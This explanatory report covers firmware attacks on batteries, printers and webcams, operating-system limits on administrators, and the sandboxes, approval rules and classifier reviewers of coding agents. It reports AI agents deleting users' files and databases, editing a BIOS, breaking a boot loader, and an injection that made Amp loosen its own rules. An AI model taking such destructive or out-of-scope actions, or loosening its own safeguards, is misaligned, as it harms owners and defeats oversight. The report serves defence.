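A laptop battery contains a chip that measures the battery's voltage, temperature and charge and reports them to the charger. In 2011, the security researcher Charlie Miller investigated whether a remote attacker could use this chip to blow up a laptop.

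*Battery Firmware Hacking* (Miller, 2011) describes how Miller rewrote the firmware in Apple laptop batteries. He needed root access to the laptop. Two passwords were also meant to protect the battery, but every Apple laptop he tested still used the defaults set by the chip's manufacturer, Texas Instruments.

Miller told Dark Reading that he had made a battery stop responding seven times. eWeek's *Apple Laptop Hack Disables Batteries, Researcher to Show How at Black Hat* (2011) describes the chips as corrupted beyond repair, so the owner would have to buy a new battery. Miller found it useful to experiment on a Texas Instruments test board to avoid damaging his real batteries.

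Charlie Miller never made a battery overheat, and he said "I can't blow up a battery" in Tom's Hardware's *Charlie Miller On Hacked Batteries, Cloud Security, And The iPad*. He could make the battery's chip report false readings, which changed how much current the battery received. But each cell had a thermal cut-off that would permanently disconnect it if it got too hot, and a separate chip would blow a fuse if a cell's voltage stayed above a fixed limit.

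Miller wrote that control of the battery might be enough to cause overcharging or a fire, but that he had done neither. Brocker and Checkoway later overstated this result, writing that his method "enables overcharging the battery" and could lead to a fire. Overcharging and fire can't be completely ruled out, because another of the battery's protection chips took some of its settings from the chip Miller controlled. But his failure to cause a fire, after a long project with that aim, is better evidence than the later summary.

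*Security researcher finds hack vulnerability in Mac battery chips* (Yirka, 2011) reports that Miller had told Apple and Texas Instruments about the problem but had not heard back by late July 2011. He wrote a repair tool that replaced the default passwords with random ones. This would presumably have blocked Apple's own battery updates too, since Apple's updater used the default passwords. Apple could easily have avoided the problem by changing the passwords before it sold the batteries. Miller made much less progress with the one battery he tested from another manufacturer, which had changed the default passwords.

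### Printers, smoke and reports of fire

In November 2011, Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University showed that they could replace the firmware in HP LaserJet printers. In their demonstration, they overheated the fuser, which uses heat to bond toner to the page. According to Consumerist's *Researchers* (2011), the paper turned brown and smoked, but a thermal switch turned the printer off before anything caught fire. Headlines such as Scientific American's *Printers Can Be Hacked to Catch Fire* went further than the demonstration, though the researchers reportedly believed that other printers might be more likely to burn.

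HP replied on 29 November that talk of fire was "false". It said its LaserJets have a "thermal breaker", hardware that stops the fuser from overheating, and that a firmware change could not overcome it. The demonstration supports HP on this point, because the researchers controlled the firmware and the printer still switched itself off.

The researchers later agreed that the fuser could not start a fire. But Cui, Costello and Stolfo added in a footnote to *When Firmware Modifications Attack* (2013) that there were several other ways to physically destroy a printer. They didn't describe these or give evidence, so this claim is much weaker than the finding about the firmware.

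That finding was serious even without a fire, because anyone allowed to print could replace the printers' firmware. The printers accepted firmware through the same channel as ordinary documents and didn't check who sent it, so no administrator account was needed on the printer or the computer. The researchers' own version could copy the documents people printed and attack other computers on the network. The researchers discovered the problem by accident while trying to add security software to the printers.

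HP admitted the vulnerability but said no customer had reported an attack. According to *Hacking HP Printers for Fun and Profit* (Bambenek, 2011), HP said that only LaserJets made before 2009 failed to check signatures on new firmware. However, Cui and colleagues found that their attack worked on most LaserJets then in production.

CRN's *HP Issues Fix For LaserJet Flaw, Doesn't Mention Burning Printers* reports that HP announced a repair on 23 December. Some of the updated printers now required new firmware to be signed. HP's security bulletin called the problem "Remote Firmware Update Enabled by Default", but several models, including the one the researchers had studied most closely, had no setting to turn the feature off. HP left these models out of its first bulletin because it listed only products that HP could offer a remedy for.

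Few owners installed the repair. Over the next two months, Cui and colleagues scanned the internet for HP printers and found 74,770 whose firmware date they could read. Only 808, or about 1%, had the new firmware. The scan covered only printers reachable from the internet, and offices that kept theirs behind a firewall may have been more careful. Still, an owner has little reason to look for new firmware while the printer works normally.

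### Webcams in 2020 and 2025

Webcams with the same weakness were still on sale long after the iSight. Eclypsium's *Perilous Peripherals* (2020) describes a firmware updater that HP supplied for the camera in one of its Spectre laptops. The updater worked from an ordinary user account and accepted a firmware file that Eclypsium had altered. Altered firmware could disable the camera or make the computer identify it as a different type of device. HP published a fix and said that future cameras would have signed firmware.

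In August 2025, Jesse Michael and Mickey Shkatov of Eclypsium presented a similar finding about two Lenovo webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD, which run Linux and installed new firmware without checking it. *BadCam Now Weaponizing Linux Webcams* explains that an attacker could make one of these webcams type commands into the computer while still working as a camera. The altered firmware would remain even if the owner erased the computer and reinstalled the operating system.

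In 2013, Brocker and Checkoway made a MacBook's built-in USB camera, the iSight, act as a keyboard. Eclypsium later did much the same with Lenovo cameras, and believed this was the first demonstration that an attacker could turn a harmless USB device against the computer it was already attached to. The iSight lost its altered firmware when the power went off, but the Lenovo cameras keep theirs, which makes the Lenovo finding more serious in that respect.

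Lenovo's description of the risk, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025), refers to an attacker with physical access to the camera. Eclypsium says that someone who has broken into the computer remotely can also replace the camera's firmware. If Eclypsium is right, a program running on the computer could do this without anyone touching the camera. Neither company specifies which type of account the attacker would need.

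Eclypsium had told Lenovo about the problem in March 2025. Lenovo worked with the chip's manufacturer, SigmaStar, and released a new version of its update tool on the day of the presentation. Owners have to download and run the tool themselves, so many cameras may stay unpatched, as most of the HP printers did.

### Why so many devices don't check signatures

The usual remedy is signed firmware, which motherboard makers adopted after CIH. Making a valid signature requires a private key that only the manufacturer has. The HP printers and Apple batteries had only a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the firmware. A checksum lets the device reject a damaged download, but anyone who changes the firmware deliberately can calculate a new one.

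A signature check needs hardware that a cheap device may lack. Brocker and Checkoway explain that the device needs permanent memory for the checking code and a chip that can refuse new firmware. The iSight had neither. The code must also fit on a small, slow processor. The manufacturer must keep its private key secret for as long as the product is in use, because anyone who obtained the key could sign harmful firmware that every device would accept. This is a lot of work for a part that costs a few dollars, and most buyers have never heard of the attack it prevents.

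Responsibility for checking firmware is also divided. Laptop makers buy cameras and touchpads from suppliers, who sell the same parts to several companies. When Eclypsium reported unsigned touchpad firmware in a ThinkPad, Lenovo replied that its supplier could not add a check to the current generation. Eclypsium also altered the firmware of a Wi-Fi card in a Dell laptop, and Windows still loaded it. Qualcomm, which made the card's chip, said software on the computer should check the firmware, while Microsoft said the device maker was responsible for that. Eclypsium thinks the device itself should check the firmware, which is safer because an attacker who controls the computer can switch off a check that runs there.

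Old devices are the hardest to protect. An update gave some LaserJets a check for valid firmware, but a device whose hardware can't support such a check stays vulnerable until its owner throws it away. According to Eclypsium, many hard drive makers began requiring valid firmware after Kaspersky exposed the Equation group's spyware.

Cui and colleagues warned against expecting too much from signatures. They examined 373 official firmware files for HP printers and found that 80% contained versions of common software components with known security flaws. A valid signature doesn't rule out such flaws, though the researchers hadn't tested whether an attacker could use them in a printer. They also objected that mandatory signatures prevent anyone but the manufacturer from adding protection to a device, which they had been trying to do themselves.

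### Using a device and reconfiguring it

On the HP printers, permission to print also allowed replacing the firmware. People who let an agent print a page are probably thinking about paper and toner. On the MacBooks, an ordinary account could both use the camera and replace its firmware, although a person can use a camera for years without needing to replace its firmware.

At the time of the iSight study, Apple's sandbox for apps had separate permissions for the camera and for USB devices. Brocker and Checkoway pointed out that an app with only the USB permission could reprogram the camera and then record video through it. Linux was stricter, requiring root or a specific permission for direct access to USB devices.

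Websites can now have this kind of access too, because some browsers let a site communicate directly with an attached device after the user agrees. Trampert and colleagues (2025) found that a site could use this access to make changes to a device that remained after the browser closed. The rules for these browser features leave security largely to device makers, many of whom have not prepared for it. A computer-use agent that clicks "allow" so that a site can use a device may therefore also let the site modify it.

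None of these studies involved an AI agent, but an agent could reach the same functions while doing ordinary work. Someone might ask it to fix a blurry webcam or a printer that keeps losing its connection, and new firmware is a reasonable thing to try. The manufacturer's own update would usually be safe. The danger is greater if the agent edits the firmware, as Claude did with Brown's BIOS, or chooses a file meant for a similar model. Cui and colleagues note that devices usually reject firmware meant for another model, which would prevent some of these mistakes. An edited file is harder for a device to detect if it doesn't check for a signature. The HP camera's updater didn't need administrator rights, so the user might not have seen a request for them.

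The battery was better protected, since any program on the laptop could draw power from it but only root could rewrite its firmware. That restriction would not protect it from an agent that had root access and was experimenting. Miller, who had read the chip's documentation, warned that it was "very easy to brick the battery" in the mode he used to change its firmware.

ChromeOS requires devices that can't check firmware for themselves to be able to block updates from as soon as the computer has started until the power goes off. An agent that starts work once updates are blocked can still take a picture with the camera, but it can't replace its firmware.

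## Limits that operating systems place on administrators

Apple's laptop batteries required root access to change their firmware, but such a requirement doesn't prevent mistakes made as root. For a long time, administrators could also bypass most of the operating system's protections. Linux, Windows and macOS now restrict administrators in some ways, mainly to protect the operating system, but this also protects some hardware.

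### Why root could control everything

Matthew Garrett, who wrote much of Linux's kernel lockdown feature, explains on his blog mjg59 that root is "a privileged user, but nevertheless a user". Programs that run as root can't directly access the kernel's memory. But Linux used to give root several ways to change the running kernel, such as loading a driver that nobody had checked. Anyone who can change the kernel can send any command to any device.

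According to Garrett, developers didn't at first see root's ability to change the kernel as a significant problem, because few computers checked whether their kernel was genuine. Secure Boot added that check at startup, but it is much less useful if root can change the kernel afterward. Lockdown blocks the known ways to do that.

Linux's kernel lockdown feature has two levels. The integrity level stops root from changing the running kernel. The confidentiality level also stops root from reading kernel memory that might contain secrets, such as encryption keys. Linux can't yet tell which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so this level blocks access to all of it, along with many debugging tools. Garrett therefore recommends the integrity level for general use.

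### What lockdown refuses

The Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists what lockdown disables or restricts. Among other things, root can no longer:

- read or write the computer's physical memory directly;
- control internal devices, such as graphics cards, without going through a driver;
- change the processor's internal control settings;
- replace the tables in which the firmware describes the hardware to the operating system;
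- use the kernel's debugging folder, which can give direct control of devices;
- load a driver that has no valid signature.

According to the manual, the hardware restrictions exist because root could otherwise use a device to read or change the kernel. Protecting the device is a side effect. A reader of Garrett's blog found in 2020 that lockdown made it impossible to lower the processor's voltage without modifying the kernel. An agent working as root would be blocked in the same way and would have to use a driver, which usually allows a narrower range of commands.

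Lockdown also blocks some legitimate work. One user couldn't use it because it prevented the computer from hibernating, even though the drive's hibernation area was encrypted. A hardware developer complained in 2021 that it blocked debugging messages for a device under development. In *Kernel lockdown patches for v5.4* (2019), James Morris, who maintained Linux's security code, submitted lockdown for inclusion in Linux and warned that programs relying on low-level hardware access might stop working.

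### The argument over Secure Boot

The news site LWN first wrote about the lockdown patches in 2012. *Lockdown as a security module* (Corbet, 2019) reports that they had reached version 34 by June 2019. Some developers thought lockdown would take control of computers away from their owners, and others thought it was useless.

The most heated dispute, in the spring of 2018, was over a patch that would turn lockdown on automatically whenever a computer started with Secure Boot. Garrett defended the idea in *Linux kernel lockdown and UEFI Secure Boot* (2018). Secure Boot lets only trusted boot loaders run, but a kernel has the same access to the hardware as a boot loader. If root can put any code into a signed kernel, an attacker can use that kernel to start an untrusted operating system, including on other people's computers that accept the same signature. Without Secure Boot, an attacker could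 replace the kernel and wait for the next restart, so lockdown would provide less security than it appeared to.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, accepted lockdown as an option but objected to linking it automatically to Secure Boot. In *Kernel lockdown for secure boot*, Torvalds (2018) pointed out that none of the kernel's existing protections depended on how the computer had started, and wrote, "Either lockdown is good or not." He also expected the link to make faults harder to trace. If someone reported a broken program, a developer with the same kernel might be unable to reproduce the fault because Secure Boot was off on the developer's machine.

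Linux Journal's *Good Lockdown vs. Bad* describes how the two sides came to distrust each other's motives. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, suspected the real purpose was to satisfy Microsoft, whose signature lets Linux start on most PCs. Garrett replied that people who disliked Secure Boot could turn it off, and Al Viro answered that some manufacturers don't allow this. Torvalds eventually suggested an explanation he would have found more convincing: the developers wanted lockdown always on, but it broke some unusual hardware, and turning off Secure Boot was the easiest way for an owner to prove they wanted an exception.

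Morris withdrew his support for the 2018 version. The version he submitted in September 2019 had no link to Secure Boot and let whoever configured the system choose the policy. Torvalds reviewed each change, "found nothing objectionable" and accepted the new version.

Garrett's side largely got its way in practice, because the companies and projects that distribute Linux added the link themselves. Bouchinet (2025), one of lockdown's current maintainers, confirms in the message *Secure Boot lock down* that distributors had done so for years and that the main kernel still had no such link. *Lock down the kernel if booted in Secure Boot mode* (Ignatov, 2026), a set of patches submitted in May, would add it to another distribution.

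### What lockdown leaves open

Each distributor maintains its own link between Secure Boot and lockdown, so a change to the main kernel can break it. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux stopped turning lockdown on automatically after the main kernel began to start its security features in a different order, according to Mosnacek's repair note, *efi,lockdown*. An owner who saw that Secure Boot was on could reasonably have assumed that lockdown was on too. Nobody had maintained lockdown itself for some time until two volunteers took over in July 2025 (Moore, 2025, *MAINTAINERS*).

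Lockdown protects only the running kernel. Bouchinet notes that most distributions don't protect the settings the kernel reads at startup, and those settings can determine whether lockdown is on.

More importantly for hardware, lockdown still lets root use signed drivers. Root can write to a drive until it wears out or install a manufacturer's faulty firmware update, because the drivers are meant to allow both. Lockdown wouldn't have affected Codex's logging. UEFI variables have the separate protection that Peter Jones added in 2016.

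### Which drivers Windows accepts

Windows also controls hardware access mainly by deciding which drivers may run in the kernel. Until recently, it accepted many drivers that Microsoft had never tested. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) describes a programme from the early 2000s that gave driver makers their own signing certificates. The background checks on these makers varied in quality, and the programme did not check that their drivers were safe. Thieves stole some of the signing keys. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed under it.

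An update in April 2026 began to end that trust on recent versions of Windows 11. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that Windows accepts drivers that have passed Microsoft's certification, plus a list of reputable older ones. Windows enforces this policy only after a trial period of 100 hours of use and at least three restarts. Both counts return to zero if Windows loads a driver during the trial that the policy would block.

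This avoids breaking computers that depend on old drivers, but it leaves them without the protection. For example, a computer may never complete the trial if its user opens an old fan utility every evening.

Once enforcement begins, a program can't turn the policy off, even with administrator rights. A person has to restart the computer and change its firmware settings by hand. Microsoft designed it this way to stop malware, and it should also stop a persistent coding agent.

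A certified driver can still be harmful. In 2010, for example, a certified Nvidia driver failed to speed up the fans. Windows therefore also has a blocklist of drivers with known security flaws, which has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11. Microsoft usually updates the built-in list only once or twice a year, and leaves out some flawed drivers until their users have had time to install fixed versions. Blocking a driver can make a device malfunction or, in rare cases, crash the computer. An administrator can turn the blocklist off in the Windows Security app, so it is easier to remove than the newer policy.

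Microsoft recommends using a list of allowed drivers, where possible, instead of a list of blocked ones. This suits a company with a thousand identical laptops much better than a person who buys a new device every few months.

### The WinRing0 driver

In 2025, Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, began to quarantine a driver called WinRing0. Many free tools installed it to read temperatures, control fans or change the colour of the lights inside a PC, because Windows doesn't normally let programs reach this hardware directly. Microsoft names twelve programs that may be affected, including MSI Afterburner, Libre Hardware Monitor and the lighting tool OpenRGB, and says there are others.

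But other programs could use the driver too. Schock (2026), in *Windows Update liefert Intel-Treiber mit bekannter Lücke aus*, explains that a flaw in the driver, publicly documented since 2020, lets even a program with few rights read and change any part of the computer's memory. An administrator who installed a lighting tool could therefore give every program on the computer, including an agent under an ordinary user account, a way to gain much greater rights. Dadvar and Skadron found a similar weakness in a fan-control driver twenty years earlier.

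Microsoft is right that the detection is valid for this driver, although TechSpot called the quarantine a false alarm because nobody was attacking the affected computers. A driver can be dangerous without being malicious if other programs can use it, and most people who had installed this one probably didn't know that they could.

Some fans ran at high speed after Defender quarantined the program that controlled them. This was noisy but posed no danger of overheating. Microsoft says owners can restore a tool by telling Defender to ignore the driver, but advises against it because this brings back the risk from the driver.

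The tools' developers found WinRing0 difficult to replace. Adam Honse, the developer of OpenRGB, told The Verge that he knew of only two freely available Windows drivers that could control the lights, WinRing0 and InpOut32. OpenRGB had already tried InpOut32 and stopped using it because it conflicted with software from the games company Riot.

Microsoft requires the publisher of a new driver to buy a certificate that verifies its identity, run a set of tests and submit the results. A company that sells fans can cover the expense from its sales, but a volunteer who gives a program away has no such income. The requirements are reasonable for code that runs in the kernel, but they favour large manufacturers, whose own drivers aren't necessarily safer.

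Wagener (2026) reported in *Windows Update* in November that Microsoft's update service was still installing an Intel driver package containing WinRing0, although Defender warned about such files and volunteers had lost the use of the driver. According to Schock, the package carried a valid Microsoft signature and came back after users removed it. It turned up on one model of small Intel desktop computer, and it isn't clear whether other models received it.

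### System Integrity Protection on the Mac

Apple began to restrict root in 2015 with System Integrity Protection, a feature of OS X El Capitan. Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac* explains that root previously had no permission restrictions, and that software gained root access whenever someone typed an administrator password to install it. That software could then overwrite any part of the system.

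Only programs that Apple has signed and specifically authorised, such as its own updates, can change the protected parts of macOS. Other software can still write to the folders meant for applications. If an agent working as root ran a careless delete command on a Mac, it could destroy the owner's documents, but the protected system files should remain.

System Integrity Protection also covers drivers that run in the kernel. Eclectic Light Company's *Sierra’s System Integrity Protection (SIP)* (2017) describes how macOS required these drivers to have a special developer signature and checked them against a blocklist, which Apple updated without notifying the user. Most owners never noticed, but these checks caused major problems for a small number who used specialised software.

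### Containers and virtual machines

An owner can make a program the administrator of only a container or a virtual machine, instead of limiting what it can do as administrator of the whole computer. Containers and virtual machines separate the program from the hardware in different ways.

A container is a group of programs with its own view of the files, processes and network. It shares the kernel of the host, the computer it runs on. Root inside a container can install software there, but the host's kernel normally hides most devices from it and blocks it from loading drivers. These restrictions are settings that people often relax when a program needs a piece of hardware. A container started with access to every device gives the hardware very little protection.

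A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, which usually includes a simulated drive and simulated firmware with its own UEFI variables. If the MSI owner had deleted everything inside a virtual machine, he would have lost only simulated settings, and he could have restored them from a saved copy in minutes. The boot loader that Shlegeris's agent broke could have been restored the same way if it had been in a virtual machine. Microsoft treats a virtual machine as a security boundary, so it counts a flaw that lets a virtual machine crash its host as a vulnerability.

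Containers and virtual machines don't prevent wear or heat. A simulated drive is usually a file on a real one, so Codex's log would have worn out the same flash memory from inside a virtual machine. Calculations also run on the real processor and heat it. The host can limit how much a container or virtual machine writes and calculates, but only if somebody sets the limit.

A host can pass a real device, such as a graphics card for training an AI model, through to a virtual machine, whose own driver then controls it directly. Hardware in the processor can still confine the device to the virtual machine's share of memory, which protects the host and its other virtual machines but not the device. Root inside the virtual machine may be able to change the device's settings or replace its firmware, as far as the device allows. Such a change is stored in the device's own memory, so it would remain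 after the virtual machine was restored from a saved copy and would affect the next virtual machine to use the device.

### Protecting a machine from its own administrator

In the 2018 dispute, Lutomirski argued that much of lockdown was pointless against an intruder who already had root access. Such an intruder could read the whole drive, add user accounts or alter the startup files to capture the owner's password. Blocking access to kernel memory would inconvenience developers without stopping any of this. Kees Cook, who supported the patch, wanted "a bright line" between root and the kernel and saw lockdown as a way to fill the remaining gaps.

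Microsoft has generally taken a view closer to Lutomirski's when deciding which flaws to fix. One of its guides states that cases involving administrators "do not have security concerns by definition", and its reply about the Surface followed similar reasoning. Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people’s egos* (2019) describes one exception, in which the company fixed a flaw even though the reported attack required administrator rights. It did so because its engineers couldn't rule out the same attack without those rights.

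Lutomirski's argument is strong for stolen data but weaker for hardware, because nothing on his list would leave the owner with a broken computer. He also assumes an intruder who will look for another way in when one is closed. A faulty script doesn't do that, so closing one dangerous route can prevent an accident even if others remain open. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is somewhere between the intruder and the script. Microsoft's guide adds that problems involving administrators "are still reliability issues", which would reasonably include a laptop disabled by its owner's agent.

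Stolen accounts are a less convincing reason to limit administrators. The attackers in Poland did most of their damage with functions available to any administrator of the devices, and limits like lockdown don't block those functions. The limits do more against intruders who want to bypass the drivers and control the hardware directly, but few intruders have wanted to do that.

The better objection is that these limits restrict the owner's freedom. Garrett himself called it "abhorrent" when owners aren't allowed to decide which software their devices trust. The Windows driver policy handles this fairly well, because a person at the keyboard can turn it off but a program running under that person's account cannot. However, home users who want to allow a single blocked driver have to turn off the whole policy.

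Linux distributions that tie lockdown to Secure Boot have a similar problem. Bouchinet objected in 2025 that users shouldn't have to turn off a firmware protection because of a kernel feature. Someone who only wants to lower the processor's voltage may end up turning off Secure Boot, which was apparently the only protection for the embedded controller in Darcy's Surface.

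## What agent sandboxes and permissions restrict

Kernel lockdown and driver rules apply to every program on a computer. Coding agents can add limits that apply only to themselves. Codex and Claude Code use both sandboxes and rules about who must approve a command before it runs.

### Default rules in Codex and Claude Code

| | Codex (June 2026) | Claude Code (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox when first installed | On | Off |
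| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder and a temporary folder |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | None | Only sites that someone has allowed |
| Windows without its Linux subsystem | Has its own sandbox | No sandbox |
| Who reviews risky actions | The user | On most individual and team plans, a second AI model |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the project folder or runs a command that needs the network. Codex also asks before an add-on tool takes an action that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, but this doesn't protect against dangers the maker didn't foresee.

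According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and add-on tool servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without the sandbox. Users can set Claude Code to not start in that case.

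Both products stop sandboxed commands from changing the agent's own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, that let planted instructions make the agent loosen its own rules.

The two sandboxes set limits on files and network addresses, not on devices directly. On Linux, the file limits should still protect most hardware, because the files that represent devices and UEFI variables are outside the project folder. This is an inference from how Linux works, and neither company promises it.

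The sandboxes don't contain computer-use agents in the same way. When Claude operates the screen and mouse, it works on the user's actual desktop, and the user approves each application it may use. According to OpenAI, Codex also asks the user to approve applications, even when a second model reviews its other requests.

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a Windows 11 feature that gives an agent its own account and its own desktop session, which Microsoft calls an agent workspace. An administrator has to turn the feature on. A separate account with ordinary rights should keep an agent from accidentally using its owner's administrator rights, but it would not limit drive wear or heat.

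### Who notices a dangerous command

In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace manual mode with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

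The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so asking a person to check everything the classifier passed would have added very little.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own computers, but the gap is probably too large for these problems to reverse the result.

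It's less clear how well a classifier would recognise a danger to hardware. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the test commands involved a device. In Darcy's case, a human or model reviewer would have seen scripts for the brightness setting he had asked about. To recognise the danger, the reviewer would have needed to know that those scripts could harm the embedded controller.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits an agent that keeps trying, but only if the classifier recognises the early attempts as dangerous.

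Codex also has an optional reviewer. It allows low-risk and medium-risk actions where the policy permits them, allows high-risk actions only if the user has clearly authorised them, and refuses critical ones. It doesn't examine anything that Codex can already do inside the sandbox.

### Full access and the deleted files

Codex's full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI marks it "not recommended" in its documentation. Claude Code's nearest equivalent is bypass mode, which approves almost every action, although Anthropic notes that rules forbidding a particular tool still apply. A user can keep the sandbox on in this mode, but if a command fails inside it, Claude can by default run the command again outside without asking. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

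Full access doesn't give an ordinary user account administrator rights. An agent in this mode normally can't delete UEFI variables unless the person has started it as root or let the account become root without a password. Many developers have set up passwordless root access for convenience, and for them full access can include the firmware.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6, the model Codex was using, had deleted people's files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, said in a statement Willison reproduced that this was most common in full-access mode, without the sandbox or the automatic reviewer. The model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting programs use to find the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

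Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports complaints from the investor Matt Shumer, who said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos, who said he had lost a whole production database. OpenAI called such incidents extremely rare but didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The phrase "most common" also doesn't rule out cases in other modes.

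Even so, the explanation shows why a sandbox would have helped. The home folder is normally outside the project folder, so the kernel would have blocked the deletion regardless of the model's mistake. In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). That check should prevent this particular mistake, but a sandbox also prevents mistakes that nobody has made yet.

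Scheduled tasks add to the risk because nobody is watching them. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March 2026 says these tasks run without approval prompts if the organisation's policy allows it. In full-access mode, the agent can then change files and run commands with no person or sandbox to stop it.

### How Sandlock confines a command

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a research sandbox for Linux that limits memory, processor time and the number of running processes as well as files and the network. It needs only an ordinary user account. The design separates rules that are known before a command starts, such as which folders it may change, from decisions that depend on what the command does. Sandlock confines a command in these steps:

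1. The user or the agent's software writes a policy for the command, listing the folders, network addresses and resources it may use.
2. Sandlock creates a new process and restricts it to the permitted folders and network ports. The kernel enforces these limits from then on.
3. Sandlock adds a filter to the process. The filter blocks some kinds of request to the kernel and sends others to a supervisor, a program that runs outside the sandbox.
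4. The process waits until the supervisor is ready, and only then starts the command.
5. If the command asks to connect to a particular address, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection from that copy. The command can't substitute another address after the check.
6. Sandlock can store the command's file changes separately. When the command finishes, the user or the agent's software can accept the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.

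Sandlock refuses any request it can't check safely. The agent's software can also tighten the rules while a command is running. For example, installing a program's components requires the internet, but testing the program afterwards may not, so the agent's software can cut off network access when the tests begin.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, and all ten results matched the policy. A sandboxed program could read and write only in permitted folders, and could connect to a permitted address but not to another. When they split a task into two stages, only the stage with permission could read a private folder. Sandlock also stopped a program from starting more processes than its limit of four, and ended one that tried to exceed 64 megabytes of memory.

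The Sandlock sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same small command. A database ran at practically full speed in Sandlock, but at about 76% of full speed in Docker. A network round trip through the supervisor took about 55 millionths of a second instead of 20, which would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model to answer.

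These results show that sandboxing every command can be fast enough for everyday use. They are weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the developers chose the ten checks themselves and nobody was trying to break out. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs, but consider their resource limits good enough for trusted programs with bugs, which are more relevant to accidental damage.

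None of the checks involved a hardware device. A policy that permits only a project folder should also keep a command away from device files, for the reason given earlier. But Sandlock probably wouldn't have caught the fault in Codex's logs, even if it had confined the whole Codex program. One version of Sandlock can limit the storage a command's changes take up, but Codex's log stayed small. Storing the changes separately wouldn't have helped either, because they normally go to the same drive.

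### Why clicks are hard to restrict

Sandlock can check a command because each request to the kernel has a definite meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that such detailed rules are a poor fit for computer-use agents, which work through clicks and keystrokes. The same click can dim the screen or start a firmware update, depending on what is under the pointer. A rule about clicks couldn't distinguish these actions, and a rule such as "don't reconfigure hardware" is too vague for the computer to check.

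For agents that work in a web browser, a system called ceLLMate checks the messages that the browser sends to a website, since these show what a click does. There is no equally convenient place to check changes to hardware settings, because a desktop program can reach a device through many drivers and services. Approving one application at a time gives much coarser control than checking individual messages. If a person lets an agent use the Windows Settings app to change the brightness, the agent can also change any other setting that the app makes available to that account.

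Agents that call named tools are easier to restrict. In tests of Progent, a language for writing rules about tool calls, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, and the agents could still do their work. The tests didn't measure how many accidents such rules would prevent.

For now, the companies largely leave writing the rules to users, who may have no security training. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's guidance to "enable only the connectors needed for the current task". They suggest that a model could help by asking the user questions when it is unclear which permissions a request needs. That seems more realistic than expecting people to write rules for every task, though they would still need to understand the questions.

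### What each protection stops

The table compares five protections against the kinds of damage in the published cases. Entries in italics are inferences from how the protection works, and the others are based on a documented case, test or rule.

| Effect | Ordinary user account | File sandbox | Virtual machine | Resource limit | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted firmware settings | Normally stops it | *Stops it* | *Stops it* | *No effect* | *Unreliable* |
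| Overwritten device firmware | Depends on the device | *Usually stops it* | *Stops it, except on devices passed through* | *No effect* | Unreliable |
| Changed voltage or fan speed | Usually stops it | *Usually stops it* | Usually stops voltage changes | *No effect* | *Unreliable* |
| Drive wear | No effect | No effect on the Codex log | *No effect* | Stops it, if the limit counts total writes | *No effect on logs* |
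| Heavy computing load | No effect | *No effect* | *No effect* | *Reduces it* | *Rarely helps* |

The first three effects require access that a program doesn't need for its normal work, so restricting access is usually enough to prevent them. The exceptions are devices and drivers that accept the necessary changes from an ordinary account, such as the old MacBook cameras and Dadvar and Skadron's fan-control driver.

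A file sandbox can't restrict what the agent does through an add-on tool or approved application that runs outside it. It also offers little protection to a networked printer or router once the agent has permission to connect to that device.

Preventing drive wear and heavy loads requires limits on how much data an agent can write and how much computation it can run, but there is little evidence that such limits work. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on only one model of phone, and Wang and Zheng describe a limit on processor time but don't report testing it.

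Human approval is the weakest of these safeguards. Brown and the owner of the MSI laptop both thought about what they were doing and still failed to foresee what would go wrong. A person who approves an agent's command will often have thought about it less than they did.

### A request to dim the screen

If someone asks an agent to dim a laptop's screen to 40% in a shell with administrator rights, the agent will probably find the documented brightness function, use it and finish within seconds. If that fails, the shell lets the agent try anything else the account allows, including commands to the embedded controller, and the administrator rights last until somebody closes the shell. If the agent asks for approval, the person sees a script and has to judge whether it is safe.

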